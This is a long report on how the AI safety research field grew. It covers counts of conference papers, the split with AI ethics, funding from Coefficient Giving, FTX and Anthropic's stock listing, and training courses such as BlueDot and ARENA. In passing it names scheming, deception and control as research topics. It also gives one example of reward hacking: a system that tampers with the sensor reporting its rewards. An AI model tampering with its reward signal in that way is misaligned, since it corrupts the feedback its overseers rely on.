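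The list suited recruitment because a student could start work without first accepting any forecast about superintelligence. Amodei and his co-authors chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today", described them in ordinary machine learning terms and connected them to an existing literature. The list still reflected older worries. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) links side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence.

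The wording also narrowed the subject. Amodei and colleagues sorted failures by where in the technical design process something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tries to match three of the problems with real cases and identify what such frameworks miss. The original scheme works well for failures caused by a badly chosen objective, but less well for those caused by how an organisation bought or used the system.

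Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, which gave this research a base in a university. Unlike a conference or a grant lasting a few years, a centre can take new doctoral students every year and train them for a recognised degree. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, later became another such base. By one search's count of safety papers at major conferences, Mila led 46, compared with 48 for the MATS training programme and 42 for Google DeepMind. The method was more lenient to Mila than to the companies, so the ranking is only approximate.

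### Counting the papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the three leading ones are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The papers these conferences accept give a rough measure of how far AI safety has entered mainstream research.

| Year | Papers on AI safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
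| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model sorted all 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The borders between these classes are blurred. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears, and it does not measure whether a paper reduces any serious risk.

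The Puerto Rico conference seems to have given the field some early respectability, but it probably explains only a small part of the later growth. Safety's share was still 1% in 2022, seven years after the conference, and rose steeply only after ChatGPT had made capable language models familiar. Researchers thanked FLI for funding in 8 of the papers, compared with 120 for Open Philanthropy. This comparison understates FLI's role, because its first grants had mostly run out before the count begins.

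*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) gives a second count of safety papers. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. One model picked out possible safety papers, and another kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal or equal to other goals. A model from a different developer agreed with 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep. After correcting for chance, it agreed much less on how central safety was to a paper.

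Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability has 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and alignment training has 398. Four other topics have only 28 papers between them, or 1.3%. These are scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, and control, which means keeping a system safe even if it works against its developers. In the count of the three large conferences, the same three topics make up about 60% and the other four about 4%.

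Convenience may explain part of this pattern. A small university group can attack an openly available model, or study its internal workings, and measure the result automatically. Nearly 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study rely on automated metrics. Testing whether a company's newest model would deceive its developers requires access that few academics have. Some interpretability research may also help to detect deception, so the topic labels may understate how much work is relevant to it. Still, the literature has grown unevenly, and few papers study the scenarios that worried the field's founders.

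### Why much of the work left the universities

AI safety became respectable in universities just as they were losing their place at the forefront of AI research. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors (GPUs). According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that academic computer science has no structure to support work on that scale.

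Access to models is another reason. Companies keep their best models closed, and David Krueger, the Montreal professor, says many researchers feel they must join a company to study them. Transformer notes that this is only partly true, since some company employees report little more access than academics. Even so, the belief makes university work feel less relevant.

The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Academic publication is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take around three months, which he compares to three years elsewhere. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years may see little point in waiting for peer review.

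Leaving a university also has drawbacks. Companies tightened their control over publication from about 2022, as they began to sell their models. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for anything unflattering. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Non-profits such as Apollo and Redwood Research offer more freedom, but many depend on a small group of donors.

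But university research continued to grow. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at the three large conferences had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one. The search missed some connections, but most of the new papers clearly come from people outside the dedicated organisations. Much of the work on the most capable models did leave the universities, as did many of the people who set the field's agenda.

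### The charge of insularity

Critics say the community around those organisations has become too closed. Many of its members live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where they share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Such links already existed in 2015, when Open Philanthropy announced its FLI grant and disclosed that its staff had friends, former colleagues and a housemate among the applicants.

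The critics worry mainly about the effect on research. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out the exact computations inside a model) "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers who share them. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability avoid the usual academic conferences and so rediscover existing methods.

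Another group of critics compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. The researchers in those studies wanted to find language in apes and read too much into what they saw. The critics fear that safety researchers who expect AI to turn against people may make the same mistake. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

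Researchers inside the community reply that formal review is less valuable than outsiders suppose. Reviewers in computer science are overworked and unpaid, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews. Most machine-learning researchers, like safety researchers, now post papers online before any review. Authors get feedback quickly on LessWrong. Working with acquaintances also saves time. When Alex Altair was choosing people for his research group, Dovetail, he had to vet every stranger from scratch.

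The reply is convincing about speed but less so about independence, since a quick reader who shares an author's assumptions is unlikely to question them. The ape-language researchers needed critics who doubted that apes could use language at all. Safety researchers can get both quick and independent criticism by posting a result at once and then submitting it to a conference, as many already do. Three months of outside review is worth the time for work that may influence laws or the release of a model.

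### Safety and ethics

The most studied division is between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, at the ten conferences Silva and Oduro examined. They found that 11% of safety abstracts refer to harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts refer to race, and none names Black communities.

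Their definitions partly explain this result, because they told the model to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. To avoid relying on this rule alone, they also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its class. Only 3 of the 254 papers about race describe racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English counted as ethics research, although such filters are a safety measure.

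Silva and Oduro attribute the gap to the ideas behind AI safety, which they trace to eugenics and to a Western view of humanity that excludes Black people. Their counts show the neglect convincingly but cannot establish its cause, because a division of labour between two fields could produce similar numbers.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two groups work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Each paper received the score

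s / (s + e),

where s is the number of safety keywords it matched and e the number of ethics keywords. A score of 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, fell in between.

Roytburg and Miller then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

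Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. The division between the fields is real, but many researchers have at least touched on the other field's subject. By Roytburg and Miller's scoring, 51% of the people with two or more papers had used keywords from both. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work.

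Two arguments help to keep the fields apart. Ethics researchers object that concern about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller do not try to settle either dispute, but they make three proposals for cooperation:

- Shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treats social groups fairly.
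- Joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.
- Combined methods, for example using interpretability to audit a system for bias, or asking the people a system affects which values its overseers should enforce.

The third proposal looks the most promising, because each side would gain a tool it lacks. Compulsory co-authorship could easily produce papers that involve little joint thinking. Changing the conferences will take time. Roytburg and Miller presented their work at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to unite the two fields, but the conference's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

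## Coefficient Giving: one main funder

Musk's 2015 gift paid for a single round of grants. The field's steadier funding came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. The Associated Press reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with global health and farm animal welfare.

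### Karnofsky's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy judged a possible cause by its importance, its neglectedness (how little others were doing about it) and its tractability (how much extra work would help). In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied these tests to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He made AI the organisation's biggest commitment of senior staff time that year.

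Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, and thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely. But he believed the stakes were so high that even a small chance mattered a lot. A problem with a 10% chance of arising is still ten times as important as a certain one if it would be a hundred times as serious.

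The cause also looked neglected. The few organisations working on these risks had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Musk, until then the largest private funder, had turned his attention to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit.

Karnofsky's main doubt had long been tractability. He used to think that transformative AI would differ so much from existing systems that early technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because of his own forecast, since systems built within 20 years might well resemble existing ones. From conversations with researchers, he had also learned of problems they could start on at once, including a form of reward hacking in which a system tampers with the sensor that reports its rewards. He also expected the work to produce people who understood the risks, even if the solutions proved useless.

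Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle to talk, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined. Karnofsky admitted that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber. He also feared that alarming publicity would lead to premature regulation, which he thought would probably do more harm than good at that stage. This fear probably helps explain why the early money went to research and expert analysis instead of campaigns.

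His forecast has held up well, since many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. That supports his choice of cause, but it is not evidence that the grants reduced the danger.

### Lessons from other fields

Open Philanthropy looked at historical cases to learn how a funder can help a field grow. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, compared several research fields and political movements, studying bioethics most closely.

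Until the 1960s, American doctors settled questions of medical ethics among themselves. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time and called themselves bioethicists. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

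Bioethicists were ready to advise courts and government commissions when they needed help in the 1970s and 1980s. People at the Kennedy Institute wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects. They also wrote a textbook that medical schools adopted because they had no other. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of medical schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on all this.

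The story fits the argument for preparing experts before governments ask for them. But the bioethicists also had an unusual opportunity, because the American Medical Association had declined for decades to take firm ethical positions. European medical societies never gave up their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists in Europe remained less influential. AI companies have left no such gap, since they employ their own safety researchers and present proposals to governments.

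Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that hardly grew: cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines). In both, advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists then excluded them, and one society of cryobiologists changed its rules to keep cryonicists from joining. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may be unworkable. Still, MIRI's history is uncomfortably similar, because it attracted a popular readership long before it persuaded professors.

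Neoliberalism grew from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 into a dominant economic doctrine by 1980. Muehlhauser suspects that it succeeded mainly because it appealed to big business and the rich, who could afford to promote it. AI safety advocates are asking some of the world's richest companies to accept limits, so the field's funders cannot expect the same help. The American conservative legal movement may be a better model. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz argued that the movement's donors were paying for the wrong things, such as regional law firms that depended on local businesses. Many donors moved their money to longer-term intellectual work and had more success.

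Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences and research centres, often work. His sample cannot show how often, because he chose cases partly for the good histories written about them, and historians seldom write about fields that received a few million dollars and then died out.

### How a grant is made

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) describes the work after two and a half years on Coefficient's governance team. In "passive" grantmaking, someone sends in a proposal, and the grantmaker studies the plan, judges whether the applicant can carry it out and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Besides recommending yes or no, the grantmaker can suggest a larger budget for one part of the project, propose an extra member of staff or make the second half of the money depend on results from the first.

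*What's wrong with grantmaking*, an EA Forum post, objects that this method requires each applicant to have both a good idea and the ability to carry it out. With "active" grantmaking, the two can come from different people. The grantmaker looks for a gap in the field, outlines an organisation that could fill it and persuades a suitable person to found it. Coefficient's list of gaps includes the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies. In 2026 Coefficient also issued a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*.

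Existing grantees apply again when their money runs low. Staff then ask what the group has achieved and whether it could use a larger grant. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, recently received a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double what it received over the previous four years.

Open Philanthropy deliberately gave individual grantmakers a lot of influence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, linked this to "hits-based" philanthropy, which accepts many failures for a few very large successes. The process has since become quicker, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman proposed an institute to draw leading mathematicians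 into AI safety, Coefficient approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Quick approval suits a fast-moving subject, but having fewer reviewers means fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### What the money bought

Some of the field's best-known organisations began with small grants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants of $140,382 for ML4Good's training camps, $461,069 for Training for Good, which ran a fellowship in European technology policy, and about $1.6 million for the research group Timaeus. Open Philanthropy also backed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

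Recent grants are much larger. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Other bets look worse in hindsight, including Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory and is now one of the companies whose systems worry the field. Hits-based giving allows for failures, but these are usually projects that achieve nothing. A grant that speeds up the development of dangerous systems is a more serious mistake, and a funder cannot make up for it just by choosing a few winners elsewhere.

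### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, Open Philanthropy seemed to have a rival in the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a leading supporter of effective altruism, opened the fund that February. It planned to give away at least $100 million within a year. Some people left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations because money suddenly seemed plentiful.

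In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX. The exchange could not repay them and went bankrupt, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that organisations lost grants they had already built into their plans. Grants that had been paid out were also at risk, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover what it gave away. More people were looking for support from fewer funders, who could therefore be more selective. The fund had existed for less than a year, but people had changed careers for it, and many could not easily change back.

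Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The collapse made avoiding that reliance harder in AI safety because it removed the only private donor that might soon have matched Open Philanthropy.

### How much comes from one source

Coefficient's technical safety team raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Its staff was tiny, including just three grant investigators by late November 2025. The team believed that the average dollar did about as much good in 2025 as in 2024. If so, there were still good projects left to fund beyond the $40 million granted in 2024.

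Coefficient's wider total, which also includes security and field-building, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects that total to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

In early 2025 Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget this way. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026 from public information and guesses, makes it possible to check the first claim. Its five largest funders are these:

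| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Six smaller funders together gave at most about $30 million in 2025, so Coefficient gave more than 70% of the list's total that year. Its share will fall to about 56% in 2026 if the forecasts are right. The figures count some money twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another, and they leave out governments and the companies' own research budgets. Even so, Todd's "more than half" if anything understated Coefficient's share.

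This concentration matters because the field shares its main funder's blind spots. According to Todd, by January 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital minds and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Each decision may have been reasonable, but a rejected group had few other funders to approach. Coefficient has called for more funders to correct its blind spots. A few grantees already have a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters.

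### Are grantmakers scarcer than money?

Karnofsky complained in 2016 that staff time was scarcer than money, and Coefficient still makes that complaint. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. His estimate rises to 70 to 90 when he includes programme leaders and advisers. The bulletin's figures add up to about 110, but they include support staff. If 60 grantmakers have to place the roughly $1.8 billion forecast in the bulletin for 2026, each is responsible for an average of about $30 million.

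Coefficient's May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Hazell adds that he often saw promising proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to study them. Coefficient's governance team closed its open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders.

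Evidence from outside Coefficient supports this. FAR.AI has $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers, but it can consider only people nominated by experts because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more, according to its *Grantmaking* page. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that new money may take years to spend. Neither 80,000 Hours nor Coefficient is a neutral source, since 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, and Coefficient was trying to attract applicants.

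The blogger Scott Alexander raised the best objection in a comment on the recruitment post. He named five established organisations, including MATS and the outside evaluator METR, that could each use another $10 million well. He wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it works badly.

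The post's author replied that a good organisation may still need money because it wants other donors, its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or its renewal is waiting for an investigator. Most new staff would in any case work on strategy and on finding founders, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

The reply explains why starting organisations is slow, but it does not fully answer Alexander's point about established ones. Coefficient's own figures for 2026 support him. Coefficient is on course to nearly triple its spending on AI safety in one year, partly by shortening investigations and removing steps from the approval process. It is also making larger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Since it could change its procedures this much, its shortage of staff was partly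 a result of the procedures it had chosen.

Coefficient could also recruit more widely. Hazell wrote in a comment on *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* that people with about six years of experience who can manage others are the hardest to find, while eager young generalists are easier to find. The recruitment post's author partly disagreed, naming four colleagues the team had hired during or soon after their studies. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

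The shortage of grantmakers therefore mainly limits the building of new organisations, which also requires founders and experienced researchers, whom Coefficient finds just as hard to recruit. Groups that Coefficient does not want to fund, or legally cannot, would still be short of money even if it hired more grantmakers.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

The next wave of money may be far larger than FTX's. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders had ties to effective altruism from the start, and many of its employees already give to the same causes as Coefficient. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Nicole Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways shares may turn into gifts.

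Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so unlike an American private foundation, it has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic has given no timetable for payouts.

Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion. Anthropic matches gifts of shares from longer-serving staff three to one and those from newer staff one to one, which could add $53 billion. Both figures assume a share price of about $95, but the price was below $88 five days after the sale.

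The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. This is the least certain of the three sums, because nobody can enforce the pledges. The prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, warned in Transformer that donors' values can change over time. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, expects the founders to keep their word eventually but notes that very rich people often give little at first.

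This money cannot all arrive at once. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

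The founders have to wait longer, until about mid-May 2027, before they may transfer up to 29% of their shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The rest will remain locked up until November 2027 or shortly after the company publishes its third-quarter results, whichever comes first. Some gifts may then sit in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

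Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, because the donors also care about global health and animal welfare. But 1% of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

The comparison with FTX is only partly fair. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher who has urged donors to plan for this money, told Transformer that nobody could claw back past gifts if the share price collapsed. Future gifts would still shrink. A charity that hires staff relying on a revocable pledge would repeat the mistake made with FTX money in 2022.

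### Money from the companies under scrutiny

Anthropic's staff may become major donors to the organisations that check Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy recommends that outside bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic review its claims. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, led the work on the current version of the policy. Transformer reports that he has publicly acknowledged the difficulty: many employees belong to the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers.

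Donors could influence research without asking for a favourable report. The head of a small non-profit can guess how donors will react if the non-profit recommends stopping the main project of the donors' employer, and may choose a safer subject. Donors also tend to support people they know and ideas they already share. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that non-profits tend to move their programmes "toward where the money is". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

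The rules on giving also favour research over politics. American law limits how much an ordinary charity can lobby and forbids it to support candidates. Anthropic matches gifts to ordinary charities but not to lobbying groups, so a long-serving employee who gives $1,000 of shares can send $4,000 to a research institute or $1,000 to a campaign for stricter laws. The Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, cannot pay for election campaigns.

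Political work has received some money, however. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and by March its employees had given about $400,000 to candidates who support regulation. Groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful systems have the most reason to worry about funding, because few employees are likely to fund a campaign to end their own work.

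Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejected the idea that his organisation serves one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that philanthropy has to pay for oversight now because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. He said that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, and that regulators could later hire the experts they train. At another event in July, he predicted that Coefficient would not dominate the coming wave of giving.

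Berger is right that the alternative to imperfect private money may be no outside scrutiny at all. His assurance about independence is harder to accept without qualification, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but a non-profit that holds the shares will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

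TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different problem. If the money for checking AI companies comes from their shares, a fall in share prices will reduce it just when the companies may be tempted to spend less on safety. This has not happened yet because Coefficient still relies mainly on a Facebook fortune, but the risk will grow if employees of AI companies become the main donors. Recipients can protect themselves by spreading large gifts over many years.

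Recipients differ in whose money they accept. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter than that in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had published no rules on gifts from employees of AI companies. Transformer, which collected these policies, receives most of its funding from Coefficient. Its publisher does not accept personal gifts from employees of frontier AI companies.

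## BlueDot and ARENA: courses for newcomers

Many people first study AI safety in a course, well before they apply for grants or jobs. BlueDot Impact teaches the subject online to people who may have no technical background. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time bootcamp in London for people who can already program.

### BlueDot's reading groups

In 2021 a few people in Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know where to start. The main arguments were scattered across the internet, and they knew of no course that taught them. According to BlueDot Impact, they started reading groups that grew into AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum.

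Participants read at home, then meet for small-group discussions led by a facilitator. In 2022 the curriculum was a fixed list of readings, and facilitators were given only a few open-ended questions. The organisers often didn't know who had done the reading or turned up. They found facilitators by sending last-minute messages to people they knew, and a shortage of facilitators limited the course's growth.

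By 2024 BlueDot had replaced most of these volunteers with teaching fellows, who work at least half time and lead five to ten groups each. Candidates first have to lead a mock discussion. Participants tick off and rate each reading, which helps staff revise the curriculum. Staff also break up groups with poor attendance. Software now does most of the administration.

Other groups can use BlueDot's curriculum. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows it over five Monday evenings in November and December 2026. Ten to twelve people do the week's readings and exercises, then talk for three hours. The discussions begin with the race between companies to build AGI. The group's *Frontier AI Governance course* takes six evenings and starts with how to read the evidence on the newest models, such as companies' published reports on them.

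Most of BlueDot's own students also start with AGI Strategy. They can then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. BlueDot Impact says each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. The technical course has moved close to current practice at AI companies. According to *Technical AI Safety*, a participant's outline, the 2025 version covered filtering a model's training data, designing tests of its worst behaviour and detecting deception.

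BlueDot Impact says on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. It has also awarded $12.6 million in grants, partly to help people change careers. This help is needed, because some earlier graduates had expected a series of courses to make them researchers, then found the next step much harder than they had thought.

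### What became of the 2022 class

The best evidence on BlueDot's results comes from its 2022 alignment course. The organisers admitted 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 each. In early 2024, BlueDot's staff looked up all the former students online and sent them a survey. They counted 123 people (36%) working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start of the course. They gave no response rate for the survey, but this matters less than usual because the online search also covered anyone who didn't reply.

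The course cost about £150,000 in all, or £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field after taking it. That figure leaves out the students' own time and any later training. It also includes 85 people who had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course. Counting only those 20, the cost rises to about £7,500 per person.

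Even £7,500 would be cheap for a new researcher, but the figure of 20 is a judgement about what people would otherwise have done. Some of the 20 might have discovered AI safety anyway after ChatGPT made it famous, and some of the 85 might have given up without the course. Stephen McAleese estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If his count and BlueDot's were both right, people from a single £150,000 course would account for about 15% of that growth. It seems more likely that the course attracted people who were already entering the field, or that BlueDot counted jobs that McAleese left out.

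BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, points out that BlueDot defines neither an impactful role nor the group from which it calculates the percentage. Of the 17 programmes she checked, only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run the 2022 course, recognised that a course's effect is hard to isolate: "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic."

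### Five weeks at ARENA

ARENA began as a six-week course and now lasts four or five, depending on whether participants skip the first week. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by several safety organisations. ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, as Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. Applicants need to know Python, some linear algebra, calculus and probability.

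ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course and chose participants with a coding test and interviews. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. Twelve had doctorates or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so only some of them were newcomers.

A typical day starts with a lecture, and then participants work through programming exercises in pairs. They rate each day's partner, and an algorithm uses the ratings to match people who work well together. At the beginning and end of the course, they rate their own skills out of ten. The table gives the average scores for the two most recent groups with published results, and how long the later group thought they would have needed to learn each subject on their own.

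| Week | What participants build | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 | Time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics (optional) | Simple neural networks and the code that trains them | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | A small language model and tools for examining its computations | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Programs that learn from rewards | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
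| Evaluations | Tests for language models, and agents built from them | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| Final project | A short piece of research of their own | – | – | – |

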